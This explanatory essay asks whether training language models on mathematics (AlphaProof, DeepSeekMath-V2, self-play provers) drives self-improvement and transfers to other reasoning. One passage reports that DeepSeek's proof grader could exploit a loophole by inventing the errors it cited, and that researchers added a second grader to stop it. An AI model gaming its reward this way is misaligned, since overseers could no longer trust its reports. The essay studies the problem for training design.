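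An open problem is an extreme version of this. *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) gives the hypothetical example of adding Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, to a training set of 100 known theorems. The prover would learn to prove the 100 theorems and then stop improving, since no small change would bring it measurably closer to proving the conjecture. For the same reason, trying to solve the Riemann hypothesis is not in itself good training for a model.

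A finished proof and the lemmas proved along the way can serve as new training text. Failed attempts help train a model through GRPO if other attempts on the same problem succeed, and a proof with a subtle mistake is good practice for a model learning to grade proofs. Formal libraries can also be a source of new exercises. *LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) generated 12,289 conjectures from 40 files in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Of these, 3,776 were valid and too hard for one of Lean's standard automatic tools. Training on such conjectures improved a model's proofs in the same area of mathematics.

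OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem, more than twice the 51.3 billion generated in Dong and Ma's main training run. But Dong and Ma's system had a checked result for every attempt, whereas a long investigation of one problem has a single clear success at the end. A lab training on such an investigation would have to work out which earlier steps contributed to that success.

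Whether open problems are too hard to learn from also depends on the model. OpenAI's internal model solved roughly one in eleven of the problems it was given for the October release. If it solves some of these problems on some attempts but not others, those problems are now about the right difficulty for training. They are expensive to train on, but a lab whose model already solves nearly every competition problem has few cheaper problems left to use.

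### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the most thoroughly documented loop built on Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly small network (3 billion parameters) that reads an unfinished proof and suggests next steps. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean and uses the network's estimate of how many steps remain to focus on the most promising branches. Each step subtracts one point from the score, which favours short proofs.

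The network first trained on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then learned to use Lean from about 300,000 steps in proofs that people had written for Mathlib. To practise further, it needed a different starting point for every theorem, unlike a Go program, which can play itself from the same empty board each time. People had written relatively few problems in Lean, so the researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate problems written in ordinary language, beginning with about 2,500 that experts had translated by hand. This model turned roughly 1 million problems into 80 million formal statements.

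Many translations were wrong. On a test of 50 Olympiad problems, the translator got 60% right on the first try. These errors did less harm than one might expect, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean can check the result either way.

A scheduling program gave priority to new problems and those that AlphaProof had recently solved on only some tries, and gave low priority to problems that AlphaProof always or never solved. The system discarded failed attempts and learned from successful proofs and disproofs. Like GRPO, it got most of its training from problems of intermediate difficulty, though it didn't use GRPO's formula.

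Translating problems to make the exercises took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the roughly 80,000 used for the main training. A TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day.

For the hardest problems, the researchers added another round of training aimed at a single target. Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas. A copy of AlphaProof then trained on these variants together with the original. Solve rates rose with the computing power spent on each problem:

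| Average computing per problem | Past Olympiad problems, without geometry | Putnam problems (undergraduate competition) |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last tenfold increase in computing added 10.6 percentage points on the Putnam problems but only 4.4 on the Olympiad ones. Combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, was the main weakness. With training on variants, AlphaProof solved about three quarters of the Olympiad problems in algebra and number theory but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), it solved three problems, each after two or three days of this training, but it solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. A separate system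 solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

When a problem is too hard for a model to learn from directly, the model can train on variants of it, because it can solve some of these and be rewarded long before it can solve the original. This is the best technical reason to think that work on a famous conjecture could improve a model. In AlphaProof, however, this training went into a specialised copy of the model for the problem at hand. To improve its general model, a lab would also have to train that model on the new proofs.

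Hubert and colleagues see research mathematics as a different kind of challenge because competition problems use a fixed stock of concepts, while research often requires new ones. They leave open how an AI would judge which new concepts are interesting. Later Lean systems have done much better than AlphaProof in competitions and have begun to contribute to research. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam. AxiomProver and Harmonic's Aristotle have also formalized solutions to open problems posed by Erdős.

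### Teaching a model to grade proofs

Mathematicians write nearly all their proofs in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check. A program also cannot grade a proof by comparing final answers. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to grade these proofs instead.

DeepSeek collected 17,503 competition problems and had one of its earlier models write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. DeepSeek then trained a grading model to predict these scores. The model's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's, so if it gave 0.5 to a proof the expert had scored 0, its reward was 0.5.

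This left a loophole, because the grader could correctly score a bad proof at 0 but invent the error it reported. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader to judge whether the reported errors were real, and multiplied the first grader's reward by the second one's score. This raised the average quality of the error reports from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate. The quality figures came from the second grader, so they are less independent than an expert's ratings would be.

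Once they had the grader, they trained a model to write proofs and then assess its own work. Proof quality made up 76% of the reward and the accuracy of the self-assessment 24%. A worthless proof that the model rated perfect got 0, a worthless proof whose faults it described accurately got 0.24, and a correct proof with an accurate assessment got the full 1. The best strategy was to find and fix as many mistakes as possible before submitting.

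As the proofs improved, their mistakes became harder to spot, so the grader needed harder examples. The researchers produced these automatically by running the grader many times on each proof and taking a vote on whether each reported error was real. If enough reports giving the lowest score survived the vote, the proof received that score. If no real error turned up, it received a 1. Unclear cases went to experts or were thrown out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human labelling, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

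The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. For each problem, it first generated 64 candidate proofs, then checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Human experts marked the final proofs. The hardest Olympiad problems were still difficult for it.

This loop's weak point is that the grader is also a language model. If it reliably misses some kind of error, all 64 checks will miss it, and the automatic procedure will label the faulty proof as correct and train the next grader to do the same. The spot checks are reassuring for competition problems, but research proofs are longer and draw on less familiar material, and a lab would have fewer experts able to check them. Lean avoids this problem because it checks proofs without a language model, which is a good reason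 for a lab to use it alongside the grader.

OpenAI also chose ordinary language for its gold-medal result at the 2025 IMO. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alexander Wei, who led the project, says that progress on hard-to-verify tasks excited the team early on. Wei considered Lean narrower, because people can reason informally about much more of the world than they can formalize. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) cites a colleague of Wei's, who said that the model had "very little IMO-specific work" and came from the same reinforcement learning system as OpenAI's general agent. The researchers did not describe the training method in detail.

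Informal proofs are a good place to develop training methods for tasks without a reliable checker, because a program has difficulty grading them but experts can still say fairly definitely whether a grade was right. The methods would still have to work on those other tasks. This differs from the usual account, in which mathematics is attractive for training because it is easy to check. Easy checking helps a lab get started, but a method that depends on it is of limited use to a company that wants to automate research.

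Noam Brown, a member of the IMO team, noted that if a model thinks about a problem for 1,500 hours, testing it on that problem also takes 1,500 hours. During training, a lab cannot reward an attempt until it ends, so longer problems slow both training and testing, even when computing power is plentiful.

### Models that invent their own problems

A lab with a good checker but too few problems could have its model write more problems. Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) does this with one model in two roles. As conjecturer, the model takes a proved theorem and a lemma from its proof and writes a related statement. As prover, it makes 32 attempts to prove each new conjecture and each statement in an existing collection that it has not yet proved.

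The conjecturer learns from conjectures that the prover solves at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts, with a proof that uses the chosen lemma. A filter removes long-winded statements with short proofs. Another step favours topics similar to those of the statements still unproved, so that the model doesn't keep producing the same sort of conjecture. In one case the model started from the fact that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, and proposed that 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)^(2n) for every positive whole number n.

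After 48 rounds, 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs, STP had proved 28.5% of the collection. The previous best was 13.2%, by a system that trained only on its proofs of the given statements. The two started from different models, so the training method may not account for the whole difference. Dong and Ma ran a fairer test in Isabelle, another proof assistant, where they switched from self-play to the older method partway through training. Self-play improved faster from the same starting points. In the same experiment, the prover solved at least 47% of the invented conjectures, which gave it much more to learn from.

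STP still depended on people for its initial proofs and for the collection that kept its conjectures on topic. With 3,200 attempts per problem, it solved only 8 of 644 problems from past Putnam competitions. Faulty statements partly limited its results on the original collection, since Dong and Ma estimate that only between 38.7% and 68.5% of it is provable.

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) considers how far such a system could go. It treats theorems as points in a network and links two if every prover of a given type has nearly the same chance of proving each. If the chances for linked theorems can differ by at most 10 percentage points, any route from a theorem that a prover always proves to one that it never proves must have at least ten links. The framework assumes that a conjecturer can efficiently find the theorems linked to a given one, which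 may be most of the difficulty with a famous conjecture.

Other systems train without problems written by humans. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes two from 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, which each start with a single trained language model that learns to set problems at the edge of its own ability. In Absolute Zero, the model invents programming tasks and a computer runs the code to determine the right answer. R-Zero has no such check and treats the most common answer among the model's attempts as correct, so it rewards any mistake that most attempts share.

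According to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), methods of this kind improve quickly at first but become unstable and collapse after a few rounds. The problem-setter drifts towards trivial or impossible tasks, from which the solver learns nothing.

*Survive or Collapse* (2026) examines which safeguards prevent this. In its experiments, a problem-setter writes a short Python function and an input, and a solver predicts the output. The researchers tried seven combinations of rewards for the two roles, with and without a filter on which tasks could enter the training data. Without the filter, training collapsed irreversibly under all seven combinations. Giving the problem-setter access to the true answers sped up the collapse if the solver's reward did not depend on those answers. The main results also held in a much simpler artificial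 language.

Systems from 2026 control the supply of problems more carefully. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) has the solver try each new problem several times and keeps only those the solver gets right on some tries but not all. It removes duplicates and mixes new problems with old ones in a ratio of four to one. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), which works on formal proofs, finds that invented problems get worse over long runs if the conjecturer's reward depends only on how the solver does. Earlier experiments were too short to show this.

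*Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* describes an agent that starts with only axioms and rules of inference. The agent alternates between searching for proofs and picking out useful theorems, which it reuses as lemmas. It found tens of thousands of theorems, including proofs of some human-written benchmark problems, and its library helped a language model prove more. A checker and axioms can therefore be enough to begin learning some mathematics. But people wrote the training rules in all these systems, as they did for STaR, so none of the loops is recursive self-improvement by itself.

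### Does the training add new abilities?

Reinforcement learning raises scores, but researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. This matters for recursive self-improvement because a loop that only improves reliability will eventually stop making progress, once the model can reliably do everything it could previously do only occasionally.

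*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them on all the benchmarks tested when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

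Suppose, for example, that a model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 1%. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and B only 0.01% of the time. Its average score on a single attempt has risen from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model will almost certainly solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model has less than a 3% chance of solving B. Training has made the model much more useful for everyday work but worse at finding rare solutions.

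With hundreds of attempts, a model may also reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues checked by hand the reasoning on the hardest problems the models solved. On one benchmark, the original model gave at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. They also found that the original model was already fairly likely to write the trained model's solutions, though they tested this on only two problems. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, did extend the range of problems a small model could solve.

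*Spurious Rewards*, a second paper from 2025, raised doubts about how the rewards improved models. Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a mathematical version of Alibaba's Qwen model with random rewards. Its score on a standard test rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 when the rewards reflected correct answers. The training seems to have strengthened the model's existing tendency to work through problems in computer code. Random rewards did little to improve models from other families, such as Meta's Llama. The result is mostly a warning about experiments that rely on Qwen alone, but it also shows that a large gain in score does not necessarily mean the model learned any mathematics.

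The main reply has been that the early experiments were too small. Many of the models that Yue and colleagues tested had trained on fairly easy problems, and the researchers left open whether much more training would change the result. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, with measures to keep its answers varied. They reported that it solved some problems that the original model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest.

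*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts much of Yue and colleagues' diagnosis. Ordinary training cannot push a model past the limit of its ability because the model makes no correct attempts at problems beyond that limit, so there is nothing to reward. The paper proposes a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems, to take the model from problems it can solve to those it can't. AlphaProof's variants and STP's conjectures serve the same purpose. Training on variants raised AlphaProof's solve rates by about 15 percentage points over a long search alone, but it also required up to a thousand times as much computing power, so a longer search might have produced some of the gain.

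The distinction between reliability and new ability matters less for long proofs. If a model must get all 20 steps of a proof right, it succeeds about once in a million attempts at 50% reliability per step, and about once in eight at 90%. Training that only makes each step more reliable can therefore turn a model that in practice cannot prove a theorem into one that can.

The solutions to open problems in 2026 show that the labs' models can now produce new proofs. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning, because they cannot compare the internal models with earlier versions and because the labs also used a lot of test-time compute. If Yue and colleagues are also right about the largest models, a lab would need better initial training as well as more mathematics to keep the loop going.

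## Whether mathematical skill carries over to other reasoning

The second route from mathematics to better AI depends on transfer, which is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. Without transfer, a training loop that produced ever better provers would do little for AI research. Researchers can test for transfer by training a copy of a model on mathematics alone, then giving the original and the copy the same tests in other subjects. They can also train two copies on the same problems by different methods to find out which kinds of mathematical training carry over. A model that has become better at both proofs and programming is not evidence of transfer, because its developers probably trained it on both.

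### Reasons to expect transfer, and to doubt it

One wrong step invalidates a proof, so training that rewards only complete solutions should favour habits such as checking intermediate results and backing out of dead ends. The same habits should help with writing a long program or analysing an experiment, where a single mistake can be just as damaging. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI is among those who expect mathematical training to improve reasoning in other fields.

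A second argument concerns the content of mathematics. In *The Unreasonable Selectiveness of Mathematics*, the essayist Gwern compares it with speedrunning, finishing video games as fast as possible. People put enormous effort into arbitrary-looking puzzles in both, but a trick found in one game almost never helps with anything else, while mathematical results often turn out to be useful in unexpected places. Gwern attributes this difference to selection. Mathematicians win citations, funding and students by proving things that shorten other people's proofs, so over generations the field has come to favour results about simple patterns that recur everywhere. These results work like a programming language's standard library, a stock of tested code that makes almost any new program shorter. Gwern also thinks of neural networks and brains as large collections of small programs that combine as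 the problem requires. If that is right, a model trained on mathematics would acquire unusually reusable programs.

That last step goes beyond the essay, which explains why theorems are useful but not how training on them affects a model. The argument also fits research mathematics better than competition problems, whose answers have no other use.

Mathematical skill may not carry over to other work, because a mathematical problem usually states exactly what would count as an answer and most other work does not. A model's skill may also depend on the form in which it practised. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, trained a model on 1,000 problems in English and tested it in eleven languages. It was about 27 percentage points less accurate in the other languages than in English. Some of that gap must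 come from a weaker grasp of the other languages. But when the researchers doubled the training set, adding Russian translations of the same 1,000 problems raised average accuracy more than adding 1,000 new problems in English did (57.9% against 55.8%). The translations contained no new mathematics, so the model had evidently not learned the original problems in a form independent of language.

### Reinforcement learning against imitation

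Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 openly available reasoning models with the models that their developers had started from. They used three groups of tests: mathematics, other reasoning (science questions, programming, planning and medical questions), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a conversation. For each group they calculated the average relative gain:

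ΔR = average of (score after training − score before) / (score before)

They then defined a Transferability Index for each of the two non-mathematical groups:

Transferability Index = 100 × ΔR(other group) / ΔR(mathematics)

An index of 50 means the model's relative improvement outside mathematics was half as large as its relative improvement in mathematics, and a negative index means it got worse at the other tasks. For most of the models that had become good at mathematics, the gain did not carry over to other tasks. Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently had higher indices than those trained to imitate worked solutions, whatever their size or design.

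Since these models differed in many ways, Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct final answer. They trained another to reproduce a larger Qwen model's long, correct solutions to the same problems. Both became much better at mathematics. The first copy also improved on all eight tests outside mathematics, while the second got worse at programming and much worse at following instructions.

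The index is less reliable than the scores, because it divides by the starting score, so a single test with a low start can dominate it. On ACPBench, a planning test, the base model scored 10.7% and the reinforcement-learning copy scored 65.4%. The paper gives that copy an index of 79.6 for other reasoning. Without ACPBench, the published scores give an index of about 15 for that copy and about zero for the imitation copy. A third copy, which imitated shorter solutions, gained so little in mathematics that its index came to 741.5, by far the highest of the three, even though it got worse at programming.

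The first experiment's low starting score on ACPBench was probably due to how it set or marked the test. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the same base model at 54.3%, and reinforcement learning on mathematics raised it to 66.1%. This gain of about 12 points is still good evidence of transfer, though it is much smaller than the first experiment's 55 points.

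Huan and colleagues explain the contrast by arguing that reinforcement learning changes a model less than imitation does. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to repeat some of its own attempts, whereas imitation trains it to reproduce text that another model wrote. In their measurements, reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations less. It shifted the probabilities of logical connectives such as "But" and "So" the most, while imitation also shifted those of many words unrelated to the task.

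Cheng, Huang and colleagues used the same mathematical problems and added a second model, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Their results are more mixed. After reinforcement learning, Qwen improved at programming, science and planning but got worse at using software tools (from 30.9% to 22.7%), following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Gemma's scores moved the other way on several tests, falling for planning and rising for tool use. But Gemma had barely improved at mathematics, so it had little to transfer.

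Imitation sometimes did better than reinforcement learning. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen scored 56.1% after imitation and 47.3% after reinforcement learning. The imitation models scored exactly zero on two other tests, which looks more like a failure to answer in the required form than a total loss of knowledge.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues also examined how training had changed Qwen's solutions to 240 questions. In samples of equal size, the original model used an average of 3.24 approaches to a question and the trained model 2.66. On one programming question, the original model's 16 answers used three approaches, and after training on mathematics all 16 used the same one. This suggests that transfer is so uneven because training on mathematics makes a model favour certain approaches, which helps on tasks where they work and hurts on tasks that need an approach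 the training has made rare.

### Five kinds of mathematical training

"Training on mathematics" covers several quite different procedures. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, studied five of them, partly with models that others had already released:

- Further pretraining on mathematical text improved one model on six of eight general reasoning tests, and another on only four.
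- Training on about 10 million questions and answers from mathematics, science and engineering improved a model on four of the eight.
- Imitating short worked solutions raised a model's score on school mathematics from 40.7% to 72.4% but lowered its scores on six of the eight general tests.
- Imitating long solutions, in which the writer checks and corrects the work, improved a model called LIMO by 10.2% on GPQA and 11.8% on a logic test, relative to its starting scores.
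- Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers improved performance on several general tests as well as on mathematics.

The models had different starting points, so these results cannot be used to rank the five methods. The contrast between short and long solutions is still informative, particularly because LIMO trained on only 817 problems, too few to have taught it much science or logic. Its answers in other subjects became longer, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that the training activated a general habit of reasoning at length. This supports the argument from long chains, but it also implies that a lab can gain this benefit only once. The leading labs' models already reason at length, so further training on mathematics would have to improve them in some other way.

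### Mathematics against other training

The third premise of the self-improvement explanation depends on how training on mathematics compares with training on other subjects. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared them in *When Domains Interact*, using a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. They trained one copy of the model on each of four subjects (mathematics, science, logic and puzzles), using reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems per subject, and tested every copy on all four.

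Training on mathematics transferred poorly to other subjects. It raised scores on logic problems by 9 percentage points, compared with 77 for training on logic. It raised puzzle scores by 4 points, compared with 27 for training on puzzles, and science scores by 9 points, compared with 27 for training on science. Training on either logic or puzzles raised science scores more than training on mathematics did.

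Even the 9-point gain in science may overstate the transfer. The test, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing should score about 25%. The model scored 10.7% before training on mathematics and 19.6% after. A model that scores below chance is often giving answers that the marking program can't read, so better formatting alone could explain the gain.

Transfer from other subjects to mathematics was much stronger. Training on science, logic or puzzles raised the mathematics score by 18 to 24 points, compared with 26 points from training on mathematics itself. Yang, Wang and colleagues suspect that the model's initial training included so much mathematics that almost any reinforcement learning would bring the skill out. That fits the earlier finding that even random rewards improve Qwen's mathematics.

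Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found the same asymmetry in a larger study. They built Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems with verifiable rewards in six areas, and trained Qwen models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on samples from each. Training in other areas improved the models' performance in mathematics, programming and science. Logic, predicting what a program will do, and reasoning about tables improved substantially only with training in the area itself. In mathematics and programming, training in other areas helped mostly on the easier tests.

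The skills a model gains from mathematical training can be narrow. Two 32-billion-parameter models from other groups, trained mainly on mathematics, scored 0.5% and 1.2% on a logic puzzle about matching people to houses from a list of clues, while the model trained on all of Guru scored 45.2%. However, one of the two scored 55.7% on GPQA, compared with 50.6% for the Guru model, so mathematical training can carry over well to some kinds of science question.

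Training on harder mathematics did not carry over better to programming. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained one copy of the 7-billion-parameter model on mathematical problems of mixed difficulty and another mostly on hard ones. The hard problems raised the score on a difficult competition from 15.8% to 21.7%. But on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, the copy trained mostly on hard problems scored 73.1% and the other scored 82.3%. The two scored about the same on a harder programming test. The problems were still far easier than research mathematics, but the result counts against the assumption that the hardest mathematics is the best general training.

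The table shows results from the same or similar tests. Each cell gives the percentage score before and after training on mathematics.

| Study and model | Method | Mathematics (MATH or MATH500) | Science (GPQA) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | reinforcement learning | 60.4 → 87.8 | 42.6 → 57.7 | 29.7 → 40.6 | 69.2 → 70.0 |
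| Huan and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | imitation, long solutions | 60.4 → 85.0 | 42.6 → 55.9 | 29.7 → 21.9 | 69.2 → 42.3 |
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | reinforcement learning | 75.5 → 87.4 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 66.2 → 59.6 |
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | imitation, long solutions | 75.5 → 87.7 | 42.4 → 56.1 | 29.4 → 18.8 | 66.2 → 22.0 |
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B | reinforcement learning | 80.9 → 82.9 | 38.1 → 35.9 | 30.5 → 30.8 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
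| Cheng, Huang and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B | imitation, long solutions | 80.9 → 80.3 | 38.1 → 32.8 | 30.5 → 8.9 | 69.3 → 23.9 |
| Yang, Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | reinforcement learning | 40.6 → 66.3 | 10.7 → 19.6 | – | – |
| Zhou and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder | further pretraining | 18.7 → 34.8 | 23.2 → 25.3 | – | – |
| Zhou and colleagues, Mistral-7B | imitation, short solutions | 12.3 → 22.5 | 30.0 → 27.9 | – | – |

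The same Qwen model has starting scores of both 60.4% and 75.5% on MATH500, so the testing procedure can affect a score as much as some of the training does.

Other recent experiments also find modest gains. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that small models trained only on mathematics kept or slightly improved their scores in general reasoning and programming. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved a more even mix of skills than imitation did, but produced limited absolute gains outside mathematics. Results also depend on the algorithm. In *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026), a small model trained on the same mathematical data scored 30.9% on GPQA with a modified reward and 28.3% with ordinary GRPO.

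Training on a mixture of subjects seems to work better than training on mathematics alone. In the Guru experiments, a simple mixture of all six areas generally matched or beat training on only the target area, although the mixture was six times as large. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to their 48,000 mathematical ones, Qwen's score rose from 23.6% to 30.2% on a programming contest test and from 33.1% to 46.2% on a hard mathematics competition.

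The order of training can matter too. Yang, Wang and colleagues found that a model trained on mathematics and then science did 2.5 points better at science than one trained on science alone. When the order was reversed, the model did 12.9 points worse, because training on mathematics had undone much of the science training.

A lab that accepted these results would include mathematics in its training but would have no reason to rely on it. If it wanted models that program better, it would train them on programming. Zhou and colleagues do give some support to mathematics as general training, since they also tried collections of programming and mixed reasoning tasks and found that none of those generalised well across all domains either.

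### Mathematics as a carrier for other skills

Mathematical problems can also help pass on skills that a model did not learn from mathematics. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a teacher model scores each token. The score is positive if the teacher would have been more likely than the student to write that token, and negative if less likely. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, trained students this way on mathematical problems alone and then tested them on programming and science.

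When the teacher and student came from the same base model, the student's programming scores approached the teacher's, almost as if it had trained on programming problems. When the teacher came from a different base model, the student improved mainly at mathematics, even if that teacher was stronger.

This is a weaker kind of transfer than the self-improvement explanation needs, because the teacher already had the other skills. One teacher was worse at science than its student, and it lowered the student's science score whether the training problems came from science or from mathematics. The method copies a teacher's general way of reasoning, including its weaknesses, so a lab that combines a mathematics teacher with a programming teacher cannot confine each one's influence to its own subject. Li and colleagues found that changing the balance between teachers raised some of the student's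 abilities and lowered others.

Problems that the teacher never solved worked as well for training the students as those it always solved. Unlike GRPO, the method works even when every attempt fails, because it scores each token whether or not the answer is right. A lab could therefore train a smaller model on open problems, but it would gain little, since grade-school problems gave the students more than 80% of the usual improvement.

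### How much these experiments say about the labs

The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from small open models and from school or competition problems. The largest models have 32 billion parameters, and the reinforcement learning often lasted only a few hundred steps. The researchers mostly rewarded correct final answers, not proofs, and none of them trained a model on research mathematics. Gwern's argument, which applies best to research mathematics, therefore remains untested.

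This could bias the results in either direction. A small model has basic habits to learn, such as laying out its reasoning and answering in the right format, so the experiments may exaggerate what a leading lab would gain. But a few thousand competition problems may be too few to teach any deeper skill. Cheng, Hao and colleagues saw a similar pattern at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, which is mildly reassuring, but the labs' models are probably much larger and have had far more reinforcement learning.

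The labs could settle whether mathematical skill carries over in their own models by training one copy without the mathematics and comparing the two on other reasoning. They may well have done so, but they keep their training data and most such comparisons private. For the largest models, outsiders have to rely on test scores.

### Do test scores share a common cause?

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on 17 tests. The median rank correlation between pairs of tests was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. It was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore a fairly good guide to its rank in programming.

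Scores in mathematics and other subjects could be correlated across models without any transfer of skill. A model from 2025 beats one from 2020 at nearly everything, because its developers used more computing power and better data for every subject. Epoch AI warns that correlations will be higher for this reason when the models tested span a wide range of release dates.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for common factors using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. The first sum accounted for about half the variation, and every test had a positive weight in it, including tests of advanced mathematics and software repair. A second, much weaker factor separated models that were good at operating computers and completing office tasks from those good at vision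 and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on this second factor were all versions of Claude, hence "Claudiness" in the title.

Epoch AI offers two interpretations of the first factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because labs pay to improve them all. Epoch AI takes the second factor as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

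Claude's later work on the Riemann hypothesis is consistent with both worlds. It fits the deep world if Anthropic's models became good at mathematics as a by-product of other training, and the contingent world if Anthropic set out to make them good at it. Mathematics is exceptionally valuable for recursive self-improvement only in a version of the deep world, and even there a lab could improve the shared ability by training on something else.

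The results of such analyses also depend heavily on which tests and models are used. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that two studies from 2023 disagreed about whether language models have one general factor or three. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that a single factor explained 92% of the variation on four tests among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among models released after September 2024, when labs began to specialise in long reasoning. The drop would suggest that models' abilities have become less closely correlated, but the later group contained just four models, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

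### Unevenness within mathematics

Mathematical skill seems less likely to carry over to quite different work if it does not carry over between branches of mathematics. In an interview for Epoch After Hours' *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* (2026), Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, argued that models were much better in some branches than others. They were very good at proving inequalities, where they could explore examples by writing code and training data is probably plentiful. They made real attempts to solve combinatorics problems. In algebraic geometry, they could recall more facts than a graduate student, but mostly looked for a published result close to the question and added one or two steps of reasoning.

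Litt told Epoch AI that this was an impression, not a measurement, and his view of the models' ability has since changed a great deal. In March 2025 he had bet, at three to one, that by 2030 AI would not be able to produce, on its own and at a cost comparable to that of human experts, papers that matched the best few of 2025. In February 2026 he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), and Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that he had conceded by August. A month later, Litt (2026) wrote in *A beginning for mathematics* that AI systems were resolving major open questions on their own.

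The models' progress shows that Litt underestimated how quickly their abilities would rise, but those abilities could still be uneven. OpenAI's ten results in August ranged from group theory to combinatorics. Soon afterward, Gowers wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that models still did not seem better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics. If they were, they would have produced many more results, given their speed. Gowers also rejected the idea that models are good only at finding counterexamples, since they had proved difficult statements too. He did not claim to have a satisfactory account of which problems suit them.

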